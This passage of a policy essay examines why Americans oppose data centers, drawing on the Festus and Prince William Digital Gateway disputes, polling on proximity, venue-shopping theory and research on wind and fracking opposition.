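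Eight days later, all four incumbents on the ballot lost, none with more than 35% of the vote, according to KMOX's *Festus Voters Oust Councilmen Amidst Data Center Fight*. Three of them had backed the deal, though some reports said all four had. The fourth, Brian Wehner, supported the earlier steps but voted against the final agreement, according to the roll call in Leader Publications' *No plans yet submitted for proposed Festus data center project*.

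The winners had campaigned against the data center and for transparency, so the election can't show which mattered more. One winner, Rick Belleville, called transparency a major reason he ran, while another, Dan Moore, credited transparency, the project itself and a feeling that the council ignored people, according to KCUR's *Voters in a Missouri town ousted every incumbent council member* (2026). Voters may have been punishing more than the last vote, since they also defeated Wehner, but anyone who just wanted the firmest opponent would have replaced him too. The account of Erica Carter, who lives a few minutes from the site, fits the process view well. She had never heard of a data center before her first meeting and didn't want to help organize against one. She changed her mind while listening to Clayco's chief executive because she thought he was not telling the truth, she said in KCUR's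 *Missouri residents opposed a data center. Their effort became national news* (2026). The account of Mary Fakes, whose house is about 300 yards from the site, fits the local-cost view better, because she told KBIA she was worried about water and her daughter's health.

The election did not stop the project. Richards, who denies that anyone did anything wrong, called the contract "set in stone." Opponents petitioned to recall him and three council members, but the council rejected the petitions 4–3. In August a judge dismissed the case over them (Carbery, *Festus council recall suit dismissed*). A lawsuit alleging that the city evaded the open-meetings law has a hearing on December 10. Meanwhile, CRG has become more open. In June it announced an information website and a smaller design with wider setbacks (CRG, 2026), and in July it held a public webinar. Residents had wanted that kind of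 detail the previous autumn, before the council rezoned the land.

### The Prince William Digital Gateway

The Digital Gateway in Northern Virginia began in late 2020, when landowners along Pageland Lane who wanted to sell to data center developers approached members of the Prince William County board, according to All Virginia News' *Failed Digital Gateway data center project changed Northern Virginia’s future* (2026). In November 2022 the board amended the county's long-range land-use plan to allow for data centers there. Two developers, QTS and Compass, then applied for three rezonings covering 1,760 acres next to Manassas National Battlefield Park, with room for as many as 37 data centers.

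Judge Stuart Raphael's opinion for the Virginia Court of Appeals in *Board of County Supervisors v. Oak Valley Homeowners Association* (2026) describes how the board approved the data center ordinances. The county planned a public hearing for December 12, 2023, with newspaper advertisements on November 28 and December 5. The board's clerk sent the first advertisement to The Washington Post but missed the deadline to confirm it, so it never ran. The county instead ran three advertisements, on December 2, 5 and 9. State law required at least six days between the first and second advertisements, and the county's own ordinance required at least five between the second and the hearing. No two of the three dates met both rules. The advertisements also told residents to read the draft ordinances at the clerk's office, but a resident who went there on December 4 was told they would not be available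 until December 7.

The county's planning commission and professional staff had recommended denial. A lawyer for some neighbors had written to the board about the faulty notice, and at the hearing Supervisor Robert Weir moved to postpone until the county had advertised properly. The board rejected his motion 5–3, then heard more than 17 hours of public comment. During the night the developers submitted revised commitments, which staff said they had been unable to vet thoroughly. A motion to deny the rezonings tied 4–4, and a motion to approve them passed 4–3 with one abstention, 27 hours after the meeting began.

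A trial judge voided all three rezonings, and the appeals court agreed on March 31, 2026. The county and the developers had argued that the plaintiffs suffered no harm because they knew about the hearing, and several had spoken at it. Raphael answered that the newspaper notice requirement protects the public at large, so even residents who attended can enforce it. In 2025, in a suit over the 2022 plan amendment, the same court had rejected the neighbors' claim that supervisors had a legal duty to "listen to and consider" public comments. Virginia law thus gave residents notice and a chance to speak, but left it to elected officials whether to consider their comments.

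The Digital Gateway project probably ended because it lost political support, though Bloomberg's *Giant Data Center Project in Virginia Upended by Clerical Error* (2026) attributed the outcome to a bureaucratic blunder. The defective notice stopped the project long enough for that support to disappear. The board knew about the error and went ahead anyway. It could have paid for a new set of advertisements and voted again, in 2023 or after the courts ruled. The first advertisement would have cost $7,509. Instead the county stopped defending the rezonings, after spending more than $1.7 million on the case, according to WTOP's *What’s next for the Digital Gateway data center appeal*. Compass gave up its appeal in April and QTS in July. Five days after QTS withdrew, the board unanimously refused a plan amendment for another data center project of nearly 2,000 acres, as WTOP's *Prince William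 Co. supervisors deny 2,000-acre Dulles South data center plans* (2026) reported.

### The developers' reply

Developers and officials give practical reasons for secrecy. Landowners who learn that a very rich company needs their field will raise the price, and the last few to sell can hold up the whole site. Companies also don't want rivals to know where they are adding computing power, or how much. An Amazon spokesperson said that cloud providers commonly keep expansion plans confidential for competitive purposes, according to The BayNet's *In The Data Center Boom, Secrecy Poses The Greatest Threat*. Officials in Calvert County, Maryland, told the same outlet that confidentiality agreements are standard when companies explore sites, and that they had no formal proposal to disclose. Many early inquiries never lead to a proposal, and publicizing each one would alarm neighbors unnecessarily.

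The argument about land prices is sound but doesn't justify much secrecy, because the developer's options to buy the land normally fix the price well before the rezoning hearing. Competition is a better reason to hide a company's name than to hide how much water it will take from a public system. Melissa Melewsky, a lawyer for Pennsylvania's news media association, told Spotlight PA (2026) that a company's attempt to limit what officials can say about public business is "a red flag." Microsoft has pledged to stop using NDAs with local governments, so at least one of the largest buyers thinks it can manage without them.

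A single county may still find it hard to refuse an NDA, because the developer can go to the next county. A statewide rule removes that pressure. In August 2026 Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, banned NDAs on data center projects at the agencies he oversees, and legislators in several states have introduced broader bans. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, the industry's main trade group, told Heatmap that developers differ in size and structure and that there was no industry standard for transparency, only "common themes" such as open meetings and sharing information on water use.

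### Whether process is the real objection

A skeptic can accept these facts and still doubt that process is what moves people. Opponents have good tactical reasons to complain about process, because a judge will void a rezoning over a late advertisement but not because the buildings are ugly or the neighbors dislike AI. The Digital Gateway case shows how little a lawsuit's grounds reveal about the plaintiffs' motives. *Virginia appeals court halts data center near Civil War battlefield* (Wittenberg, 2026) points out that residents had many objections, but their legal challenge centered on the meeting notice. The American Battlefield Trust, one of the plaintiffs, welcomed the ruling on notice while calling the project a "nightmarish proposal." Its president later vowed that the complex "will never see the light of day," so a properly advertised hearing would not satisfy him.

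Ginny Marcille-Kerslake of the campaign group Food and Water Watch told Heatmap that secrecy destroys trust, but also that full openness would not help developers "because what they're building is not wanted." If she is right, opposition causes some of the secrecy, and CRG's quiet start in Festus so soon after its defeat in St. Charles is consistent with that. Heatmap's reporter was not fully convinced, since technology companies kept their plans private long before data centers were unpopular.

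NDAs are also common in economic development deals for factories and warehouses, which seldom meet this much resistance, so secrecy alone can't be enough to cause it. Heatmap's researchers find that lack of transparency is among the top five complaints both for projects that go ahead and for those that are canceled. This shows that the complaint is widespread, but not that it affects whether a project is canceled. Psychologists have also repeatedly found that people rate a procedure as less fair when it goes against them, so some of the anger at the process is probably disappointment with the result.

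Like the local-cost view, this view has the most trouble explaining national opinion, because most people polled have had no local hearing or NDA to object to. Halper, Clement and colleagues reported in *In this U.S. hot spot for data centers* that the share of Virginia voters comfortable with a new data center in their community fell from 69% in 2023 to 35% in March 2026. There is no sign that counties became twice as secretive in those three years. People may have heard more about the secrecy, but that would make it one grievance among several.

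Still, a complaint can be both tactical and true. The drafts were in fact missing from the clerk's office, and Festus officials did keep their meetings small. The Jefferson Review also quoted speakers who said they were not against development but objected to the speed of the decision and the lack of detailed studies. For people like them, secrecy probably turns a worry into a firm objection. Such objections can be hard to reverse, and good figures evidently don't persuade everyone. Despite Loudoun County's tax cuts, only 25% of its voters in the Virginia poll said data centers had a positive effect on property tax rates. However, only 160 people in Loudoun answered, and some may have looked at the total on their bills rather than the rate.

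### The same building under a different process

If people object to how decisions are made, opposition to the same data center should vary with the process. A town that learns the company's name and the expected water use before its council rezones anything should be less hostile than one that gets the same campus after a year of private meetings. Sharing information after the contract, as with the website and webinar in Festus, should do little good because residents can no longer influence the terms.

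If this view is right, some people who still dislike the building after a fair process should also accept losing. They would vote against the project and complain about it, but fewer would sue or organize a recall than after an unfair process. A poll that asks only whether people support or oppose the project would miss that difference.

Comparing real projects is a poor way to test this view, because a developer who is open from the start may also have a better site or a friendlier town. Researchers could test it better by describing the same building to everyone and changing only how the decision was made. A later section covers whether better consultation changes opinions. Like the local-cost view, the process view gives no reason for opposition to depend on whether the computers run AI.

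## The view that data centers stand in for AI

Proxy opposition to a data center comes at least partly from views about AI rather than from the facility's local effects. For example, a farmer with a safe well, in a county that held open hearings, may still oppose a data center because she dislikes what its computers do. People who hold the proxy view think many opponents are like her, including some who talk only about water.

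The argument for this view begins with widespread unease about AI. *The Centre Cannot Hold* (ThinkLabour, Weir and Cridland, 2026), a British political newsletter, reports that in June 2026, 52% of American adults told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life, while 9% were more excited than concerned.

People who are uneasy about AI have few ways to act on it. Companies decide which models to train and when to release them. If someone refuses to use a chatbot, employers may still use one to screen that person's job applications, and canceling one subscription makes no difference to the company. Some states have passed AI laws, but in 2025 House Republicans voted to suspend them for ten years. The Senate rejected the suspension 99 to 1, but President Trump later ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court.

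A data center, by contrast, is a building people can see from the road, and in most places the developer needs the approval of a local board whose members live nearby. On this view, people therefore direct their unease about AI at data centers. Lila Shroff wrote in The Atlantic that opponents may be unable to stop Anthropic from distributing its AI model Claude, but "they can raise concerns about new construction at a local city-council meeting," as quoted in The Week's *Will the data center backlash halt AI’s advance?* The Substack essay *The data center backlash and the economic politics of AI* makes the same argument. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) calls data centers "the proxy for citizen feedback on AI itself," and quotes a Vox headline: "Americans don't know how to fight AI. So they're fighting data centers."

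The last step is weak because people who worry about AI and have a chance to oppose a data center may still not connect the two. The timing also fits the view poorly. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that views of AI stayed stable in 2026 while local opposition to data centers rose by 12 points. Defenders of the proxy view can answer that people were already uneasy about AI and gained a new way to act on it. Developers proposed hundreds of sites, and people learned from news of the first refusals that they could say no.

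Writers who call data centers a stand-in for AI make at least three different claims, often in the same article. One is that opponents are troubled by AI but think the data center is what troubles them. Another is that opponents know they object to AI and fight data centers because they have no other way to oppose it. A third is that opponents object to the power of a few companies.

### Displaced anxiety

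Psychologists call it "displacement" when a feeling shifts from its real object to a safer or nearer one, as when a man humiliated by his boss goes home and shouts at his children. Similarly, a mother who fears that AI will hurt her son's prospects as a programmer might object to a data center at a hearing because of its effect on the aquifer. Her concern about the water would be sincere, and she may never have connected it to her fear for her son.

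News coverage often assumes that data centers stand in for AI. Axios' *The coming data center comms offensive* (2026) calls them "a stand-in for much larger anxieties over AI, jobs and economic inequality." Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* supports a similar claim with the Milltown Partners poll, in which only 8% of opponents knew of a data center near their home. That is weak evidence, since few Americans of any opinion know of one nearby.

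Seb Wride, head of research at the polling firm Public First, is more cautious. In *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026), a press release from the technology policy think tank ITIF, he says that the opposition reflects concern about AI in general as well as about water and energy. He says developers have therefore walked into "an otherwise intangible argument about how fast to move on AI," but not whether opponents see themselves as part of that argument. The slides for the same poll, Public First's *The opposition to data centers* (2026), describe attitudes to AI as "critical" but also show that resource use is the public's top worry.

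*The American People Really Hate Data Centers*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that people dislike AI, big technology companies, big money and new construction, that a data center combines all of these, and that the specific complaints are mostly "what people latch onto." Its best evidence is that good answers to the complaints change few minds. The writer Jasmine Sun, whom the essay quotes, kept hearing "I don't believe them" when she talked to people about closed-loop cooling, tax payments and jobs. But people would also say that if their county had hidden a project from them for a year, so their disbelief is as much a sign of distrust in the developer as of a hidden worry about AI.

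The essay also describes a precedent from 1965, when social scientists recommended that the federal government build a national data center to hold the records of its statistical agencies and let researchers use them (Kraus 2013, *Statistical Dèjá Vu*). Congress held hostile hearings, and the government never built it. The privacy scholar Arthur Miller called the proposal a "lightning rod for the vague feelings of discontent generated by the computer revolution." Computers spread anyway, without anyone asking the public's permission. Even if some of the opposition came from a general unease about computers, the critics had a sound point about the center itself, because a single store of everyone's records would have made surveillance easier.

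Displacement explains little about how a feeling spreads among millions of strangers. The usual theory for that is the social amplification of risk, which Roger Kasperson, Ortwin Renn, Paul Slovic and colleagues proposed in 1988 to explain why hazards that experts rate as minor sometimes alarm the public. Information about an event passes through what they called stations, such as reporters, activists, agencies and friends. Each station passes on only some of the information and adds an interpretation. People act on the version that reaches them, and their actions have effects far from the original event. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania killed nobody, yet it brought stricter rules and higher costs to reactors all over the country. The same process can also make people worry too little about familiar dangers such as smoking.

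Andy Masley, a blogger who has spent more than a year rebutting claims about data centers and the environment, traces how one such claim spread. Bloomberg reported a 267% rise in electricity prices, which was the rise in the wholesale price at one point on the grid, near a New York nuclear plant that had recently closed. CBS News then presented it as an increase in customers' bills, and politicians including Senator Elizabeth Warren repeated the mistake.

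The theory fits this case well, but it does not by itself support the proxy view. Masley draws the opposite conclusion from the same coverage, arguing that if people have read for years that data centers drain wells and raise bills, they are probably angry about wells and bills. Amplification supports the proxy view only if the connection to AI makes these stories spread further than they otherwise would. Kasperson and colleagues thought such an effect was possible, because an event causes more alarm when people take it as a sign of worse to come. Neighbors might take a data center's hum as a sign that AI has arrived without anyone asking them, while the same hum from a warehouse would only be a noise problem.

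### Deliberate choice of venue

Many organizers openly say that AI is their target. In a May 2026 opinion piece in The Guardian, Astra Taylor, a writer who co-founded the debtors' union the Debt Collective, and Saul Levin called local resistance a "critical new front in the fight against tech-enabled authoritarianism," as The Week quoted them. They wrote that residents who contest a rezoning can also be resisting "job-eating algorithms, distorting deep fakes and autonomous drone strikes." Taylor explained in Democracy Now!'s *Astra Taylor on AI Data Center Resistance* that "you need to have leverage to have any kind of democratic control." She argued that ordinary people have neither direct access to President Trump nor millions of dollars to buy his favor, but that data centers give them "local chokepoints."

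Others have made the same case. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) describes a moratorium as "the only leverage we have" to force democratic control of AI. Ruddock (2025) had already put the idea in a title, *The Real Race for an AI Moratorium*, when "AI moratorium" usually meant the freeze on state AI laws that the industry wanted. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have introduced a bill that would stop construction nationally. Ocasio-Cortez said the halt would last until Congress had addressed "several of the key areas of harm AI poses," which makes it a way to press for rules on AI.

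The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider explained why people without power fight this way. *The Semisovereign People* (1960) opens with the 1943 Harlem riot, which grew out of a scuffle between a policeman and a soldier in a hotel lobby. Schattschneider used it to argue that bystanders often decide how a fight ends, so the losing side has good reason to draw them in and the winning side to keep the matter private. He had noted in an earlier lecture, *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope* (1957), that one of the most effective ways to check a conflict is "simply to provide no arena for it." Technology companies settle most questions about AI privately, but a rezoning vote is an arena that anyone in town can join.

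One of his examples is close to the data center case. Opponents of public housing pressed for local referendums on particular housing projects, which turned a national program that most voters had never noticed into a question about a building in their town. Some of those voters surely cared only about the building, but the local vote served them as well as the organizers, who cared about the program.

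Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones turned this into a theory of policy change in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). They define a venue as any institution with the authority to decide an issue, and argue that people who keep losing in one will look for another. They traced the history of nuclear power, which the Atomic Energy Commission and a single joint committee of Congress once controlled and promoted. Opponents could not sway either, so they went to licensing hearings, courts, state regulators and other committees of Congress. As the venue changed, so did the "policy image", their term for how people understand an issue, and discussion shifted from cheap power to accidents and waste.

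A zoning board can weigh noise, traffic and water, but the law gives it little or no authority to refuse a data center because AI may cost people their jobs. A refusal on that ground would be easy to challenge in court. An opponent with good advice will therefore talk about the building's distance from the property line, even if she came because of AI, so the record of a public hearing may not show why people oppose a project.

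The closest precedent may be Keystone XL, a pipeline that would have carried oil from Canada to the United States. Axios' *Data center backlash echoes fossil fuel politics* (2026) compares the two campaigns through the singer Willie Nelson, who protested the pipeline and now opposes data centers. Climate activists had no vote on how much oil the world burned, but the pipeline needed a presidential permit because it crossed a border, so they made it their target and demanded that President Obama refuse the permit. He did in 2015. Their allies included Nebraska ranchers, many of whom were only trying to keep the pipeline off their land and away from their aquifer.

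People worried about the dangers of advanced AI discussed the tactic before most of the public had heard of it. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people trying to do the most good with their money and careers, Clare (2023) observed in *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics* that people who block housing seldom say they oppose housing. They ask for it to be affordable, or kind to birds, and "Who can argue with that?" The next June, freedomandutility (2024) asked in *NIMBYism as an AI governance tool?* whether anyone had studied using local opposition to restrict data centers. In one of the post's two comments, a reader called the idea "rather silly" because demand for data centers was so high that AI companies would just pay more, and could build elsewhere if they had to. Refusals have since stopped or delayed dozens of projects, so paying more has not always worked.

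On the left, Holly Buck, a professor of environment and sustainability at the University at Buffalo, made a different objection in her Jacobin article *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026). She calls blocking data centers "a tempting shortcut" and argues that a moratorium would push the environmental burdens to countries with weaker rules and worsen the concentration of wealth. She argues that governments should instead regulate AI as a public utility. Taylor likes that goal but thinks nobody will concede it to people without leverage. She also disagrees with Buck about how much AI there should be, and thinks democratic control has to include the power to keep AI out of some parts of life altogether, such as teaching children.

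### Protest against corporate power

The Brookings article starts with anxiety about AI but soon turns to "who is in charge." It quotes Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, who warn that a few technology companies hold too much power. It also cites Leading the Future, a political fund set up to support candidates friendly to the industry, which started with $140 million, much of it from AI investors and executives. On this account, people object to who owns the computers and who will profit from them, and might object just as much if the same companies were building something other than AI.

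*What's in It for Me?* (Sagatelova and Becker, 2026), written for the center-left think tank Third Way, reached a similar conclusion from an online focus group of 100 swing voters. It says the opposition has less to do with AI than with "anger and distrust of large corporations and government." Participants watched the investor Kevin O'Leary defend his Utah data center against the conservative commentator Tucker Carlson, who asked whether 2,000 permanent jobs in Utah were worth AI's effect on other workers. Even liberal participants sided with Carlson. That exchange was partly about AI and jobs, so their reaction fits poorly with the claim that AI matters less, and one session with 100 people can't settle the question.

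Masley thinks this account doesn't fit the evidence. If people opposed data centers to strike at the companies, they should dislike the companies about as much as the buildings, and they should fight the companies' other buildings too. But only 5% to 8% of Americans strongly disapprove of Google, Microsoft or Amazon, and Amazon's warehouses are among the more popular things a company can build. He adds that a warehouse would be the obvious target for anyone who wanted to weaken Amazon's hold on their town. One reply is that people can like a company's service and still not want the company to run their country. Another is that Amazon's customers get faster deliveries from a warehouse. Masley finds this second reply odd, because faster deliveries would only increase the company's presence in people's lives.

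Some critics of corporate power worry that data centers are a distraction. In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue that AI companies want to capture the value of whole industries, from software to law and medicine, and that these companies would rather argue about how fast they build data centers than about how schools and hospitals should use their products.

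### The dispute over the word "displaced"

Many opponents would find it insulting to hear from outsiders that their worry about a well or a substation is really about AI. The claim is also hard to test if its holders count complaints about AI as evidence and dismiss complaints about water as a cover. Masley notices that commentators tend to attribute the backlash to whatever concerns them most. People who dislike big technology companies blame those companies, and people who fear advanced AI assume the public shares their fear. He has that fear himself and says he would be pleased if it explained the backlash, which is partly why he distrusts the theory. He thinks it is more respectful and more democratic to accept the reasons people give, and then tell them plainly where they have the facts wrong. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* also says the concern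 about electricity rates and water is genuine.

Companies have an interest in describing the opposition as vague anxiety, because they can then respond with better publicity instead of moving a generator. "[W]e gotta figure out a new narrative on this data center thing," the Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian wrote in August. The Washington Examiner's *We've seen the data center hysterics before* (2026) goes further, calling the opposition a "moral panic" and likening it to the antinuclear protests of the 1970s. That conclusion doesn't follow even if people are directing their anxiety about AI at data centers, since the anxiety about AI may be justified.

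Those who think opponents choose their venue deliberately take a kinder view of them. In their account, opponents are neither confused nor hysterical, and have found the one place where someone has to listen to them, as Schattschneider would have advised. But this account also implies that a woman who talks about her well is using it as a pretext, whereas the view that opponents are confused implies that she doesn't know her own mind.

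Someone can care about both her well and AI, but mention only the well because the local board can act on that. This can't fully explain why opponents don't mention AI, since surveys have no such limit and most opponents still don't bring it up unprompted. By Masley's reading of a Gallup question that let people answer in their own words, at least three quarters of opponents didn't mention AI. Willie Nelson didn't mention it either when he complained about a "loud, water thieving, light polluting" data center, although he added that no other town needed one.

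Schattschneider used "displace" in another sense, which may be more useful to campaigners. He argued that the public can attend to only a few conflicts, so a big one pushes out smaller ones. He thought the greatest danger to any cause was a larger, irrelevant conflict that took away its audience. Masley fears that the fight over data centers will do this to AI safety. He writes that a politician who backs a moratorium looks as tough on AI as anyone can, and that voters may think the job is done when the next politician proposes safety rules for the models themselves.

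### How the three claims could come apart

The claims imply different reactions to changes in a project or its surroundings, so in principle researchers could tell them apart. The table lists the reactions for each claim.

| Change | Displaced anxiety | Deliberate venue | Corporate power |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same building will store bank records, not train AI | Opposition falls | Opposition falls | Little change if the owner is the same |
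| A public university will own it and train AI there | Little change | Little change | Opposition falls |
| The developer moves the project to another state | Opponents relax | Opponents keep fighting | Opponents keep fighting |
| Congress passes strict rules for AI | Opposition falls if people feel reassured | Opposition falls | Opposition falls only if the rules limit the companies |

The third row is the easiest to observe. A reader of Masley's blog guessed that most protesters would tell the companies to go ahead if they offered to build an even bigger data center in Ohio instead. If so, those protesters aren't trying to slow AI, even if the organizers say they are. Campaigners who win at home and then seek state or national moratoria look more like people deliberately using data center fights to oppose AI, though someone who wants to protect other towns from noise might do the same.

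Opponents of the same data center can also have different motives. Organizers may have chosen to fight it as a way to oppose AI, much as climate activists chose Keystone XL, while most of the neighbors at public meetings are there about the noise. In that case, interviews with leaders will make the opposition look more strategic than it is, and a poll of the whole public will probably miss the strategy.

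The bank-records comparison is also flawed, because people may assume, correctly, that an AI data center is far larger than a bank's and uses far more power. If opposition rises when a pollster mentions AI, some of the increase could be a reaction to size or power use. To isolate the effect of mentioning AI, a poll has to keep size and resource use the same.

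## Who opposes, and what reasons they give

People who object to a data center's noise or its effect on their wells should mostly live near an existing or planned site, while people who object to AI could live anywhere. Where opponents live is therefore a rough test of whether they object to local effects or to AI itself. The reasons they give in surveys and at public meetings are another, but both tests are less clear-cut than press reports suggest.

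### Do opponents live near data centers?

The most quoted figure comes from *Behind the Backlash* (2026), a Milltown Partners survey of 6,872 registered voters, in which 8% of opponents knew of a data center near their home. *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally* (Bove, 2026) presented this as the share who "actually live near one."

The figure can't show whether neighbors are more opposed than other people, because that depends on how many voters overall know of a data center nearby. If the opponents are the 34% of voters who told Milltown they would oppose one near home, 8% of them is 2.7% of all voters. The table shows what this would imply if 4%, 8% or 16% of all voters knew of a data center near them.

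| Voters who know of one nearby | Opposition among them | Opposition among everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 68% | 33% |
| 8% | 34% | 34% |
| 16% | 17% | 37% |

So the same 8% could mean that neighbors are twice as hostile as other voters or half as hostile. Bove's article reports that 23% of all respondents thought there might be a data center near their home, including 8% who knew for certain. If both figures come from the same question, the middle row is the right one, and people who know of a data center nearby are about as likely to oppose one as anyone else. This estimate is rough, since only about 550 respondents knew of one and rounding alone could put their opposition anywhere from 30% to 39%. But knowing of one nearby is unlikely to double opposition.

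If 8% of voters know of a data center nearby, they would make up less than a quarter of opponents even if all of them were opposed. Redmond Channel Partner's *Survey Finds AI Skepticism Is Fueling Opposition to New Data Center Projects* quotes Milltown's conclusion that opposition is "not primarily driven by proximity," but this is partly because so few voters know of a data center nearby. Milltown also found that attitudes toward AI and large technology companies predicted opposition better than proximity did. This fits the proxy view, but people's attitudes usually predict their other attitudes better than where they live does, and coming to dislike data centers may make people think worse of the companies.

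Many people live near a data center without knowing it. In a Pew Research Center analysis, *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas*, Seets and Radde (2026) calculated that 38% of Americans live within five miles of an operating data center, or 42% counting planned sites. In Pew's January survey, these people had views similar to everyone else's on how data centers affect the environment, home energy costs and local jobs, and were about as likely to have heard of data centers.

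This is better evidence than Milltown's because it doesn't depend on what people know about their neighborhood. But a circle with a five-mile radius covers almost 80 square miles, and people near its edge live too far away to hear the data center's cooling fans. Most people inside it also live in cities, since 87% of operating data centers are in urban areas, where a data center may look like any other office block or warehouse. Of the planned ones, 67% are in rural areas, and 39% are in counties that have none yet. Pew's comparison can therefore rule out a large effect of living in the same part of town as an ordinary data center, but it can't show how people feel about living across the road from a campus the size of a small town.

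Global Strategy Group ran a poll for the clean-energy campaign Climate Power and interviewed extra voters in counties where, according to Heatmap's records, a data center had already caused a dispute. *Voters hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026) reports that voters nationally viewed data centers slightly favorably in April, by 39% to 35%. In rural counties with a dispute, 46% viewed them unfavorably and 34% favorably. City and suburban voters in counties with a dispute were close to the national average, as were voters in counties with existing or upcoming data centers.

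Rural voters who face an actual proposal seem more hostile, but only 272 of them took part, so each figure has a margin of error of about six points. The firm also counted a county as disputed if residents had fought a project or officials had restricted one, so it chose these counties partly because people there were hostile. The fight may have turned people against data centers, or people who already disliked them may have started it.

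Regional differences are small and don't all point the same way. Gallup found opposition of 75% in the South and 76% in the Midwest, where developers plan three quarters of new data centers, compared with 68% in the East and 63% in the West. But in a Caltech survey, support for a ban was overwhelming in Maine and Vermont, which have few data centers, and lower but still high in Virginia, Texas and Ohio, which have many.

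Total opposition in Gallup's survey hardly varied by age, race, education, income, or whether people lived in a city or the countryside, though women were more likely than men to be strongly opposed (55% to 43%). Concern for the environment made a much bigger difference, with 78% of people who worried about its quality opposing a local data center, compared with 52% of those who didn't. Worry about the price and supply of energy made a difference of only eight percentage points, which is surprising if opponents are mainly concerned about their bills.

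### What wind farms and gas wells show about distance

Researchers have studied how distance affects opinion for longer with wind turbines than with data centers. In 2019, Ben Hoen and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory published a survey of 1,705 Americans living within five miles of a turbine. Of these, 8% viewed their local wind project negatively and 57% viewed it positively. Within half a mile, about a quarter viewed it negatively. Grouping together everyone within five miles hides most of that difference, and Pew's comparison has the same problem. The wind survey also couldn't include people who disliked the turbines enough to move away.

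Opinion can also change with the stage of a project. The Dutch social scientist Maarten Wolsink described a U-shaped pattern in which support for wind power falls when a developer proposes a specific site and partly recovers once the turbines are running. If opinion on data centers follows the same pattern, surveys of people who live near existing ones will understate opposition to pending proposals.

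Researchers studying wind power also developed a more careful way to talk about NIMBYism. Bell, Gray and Haggett (2005), in *The 'social gap' in wind farm siting decisions*, asked why only a quarter of contracted wind capacity in the United Kingdom was in operation when about 80% of the public supported wind energy. They called this difference between national support and local results the social gap. They distinguished it from an individual gap, which exists only when the same person supports wind power in general but actively opposes a particular wind farm.

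A social gap can exist without individual gaps. One possible explanation is a "democratic deficit," in which most local people are in favor but an active minority decides the outcome. Another is "qualified support," in which people favor wind power only under certain conditions, such as protection for some landscapes, and a particular project doesn't meet them. Only the remaining explanation, NIMBYism, depends on individual gaps.

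Data centers had a similar gap between national and local support in early 2025, but it has narrowed as national support has fallen. In Global Strategy Group's April poll, 43% supported and 34% opposed building data centers in the United States, while 35% supported and 44% opposed building one in their own community. On net, about one voter in ten moved from support to opposition when the question was about their own community. By then other pollsters were finding a majority against data centers anywhere, so a council that refuses one is usually not going against a majority that quietly supports it.

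In *Why we still don't understand the social aspects of wind power*, Aitken (2010) objected that researchers were trying to explain the gap between support for wind power in polls and opposition to local projects without first asking who had paid for the polls and how the pollsters chose their samples and worded their questions. Her objection also applies to data center polls, because one of the least hostile polls of 2026 came from Milltown, which advises AI labs.

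Fracking, the practice of pumping liquid into rock at high pressure to release oil or gas, is a closer comparison because towns could ban it. *Fuel for Debate*, Dokshin's 2017 dissertation, tracked which of 994 municipalities in New York State passed bans or moratoria between 2010 and 2013. About one in six did, but only three of the 65 municipalities within ten miles of a proposed gas well did. The chance of a ban peaked about 40 miles from a proposed well, and nine of the places that passed a ban or moratorium had no gas-bearing shale beneath them.

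Campaigns to ban fracking were as likely to start near the wells as 40 miles away, but those near the wells usually lost because many neighbors wanted the wells. Landowners there could lease their land to gas companies, and a ban was less than half as likely where they had formed a coalition to bargain for better terms. In one heavily leased town, the typical speaker against fracking owned 2.6 acres and the typical speaker in favor owned 87. People farther away also feared for their water but had no leases at stake.

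Party politics spread fracking bans further. In 2010, towns with more Democratic voters were no more likely than others to pass one. By mid-2013, after fracking had become a national issue, a town whose Democratic vote share was 12 points higher was more than twice as likely to pass one. Walsh, Bird and Heintzelman (2015), in *What Factors Drive Local Regulation of Fracking?*, also found more restrictions where more voters were registered Democrats. Counties with no proposed data center have also restricted data centers, as a later section describes.

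Data center developers pay only the few landowners whose property they need, so the comparison with fracking is limited. Other neighbors may get lower taxes, but no lease income. Support close to the site should therefore be weaker than it was near the gas wells, and living nearby may increase opposition to data centers more than it did to fracking.

Dokshin also examined 8,251 comments about fracking sent to New York's environmental agency, after removing form letters. People near proposed wells wrote more about truck traffic, property values and the character of their town, while people far away wrote more about drinking water, earthquakes, secret chemicals and renewable energy. Neighbors had a wider range of concerns than people far away, who mostly raised subjects that national media covered.

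If opposition to data centers works the same way, it could be equally common at every distance even though neighbors and distant opponents have different reasons for it. Pew's finding that proximity hardly matters would then be correct, but some opponents would still be responding to local effects, so it would be wrong to infer from the finding that neighbors are really thinking about AI.

### What people say at public meetings

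*Local community opposition to data centers is clear and growing* (Rauh, Reece and Simko, 2026) contains the largest record of what people say to local officials. The three political scientists collected nearly 150,000 transcripts of local government meetings in 48 states from 2007 to 2026 and searched them for terms such as "data center" and "server farm." They found 1,707 meetings that discussed data centers. The share of meetings that did so rose from fewer than 1% in early 2023 to nearly 10% by spring 2026. Discussion of casinos, drug treatment clinics and sports arenas, which also tend to attract local opposition, stayed roughly flat.

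The researchers split the relevant parts of the meetings into about 10,000 passages of ten sentences each. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, labeled each passage by topic, type of speaker and tone. To check its accuracy, the researchers labeled 128 passages by hand. The model's labels matched theirs on 75% to 97% of passages, depending on the topic. It rarely confused support with opposition, labeling three of 50 hostile passages favorable and one of 17 favorable passages hostile.

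The researchers tested the model on the same 128 passages they had given it as examples, so it would probably agree with them less often on new passages. High agreement is also easy to reach on rare topics. The model matched the researchers on noise 97% of the time, but a model that never detected noise would also have matched them on most passages.

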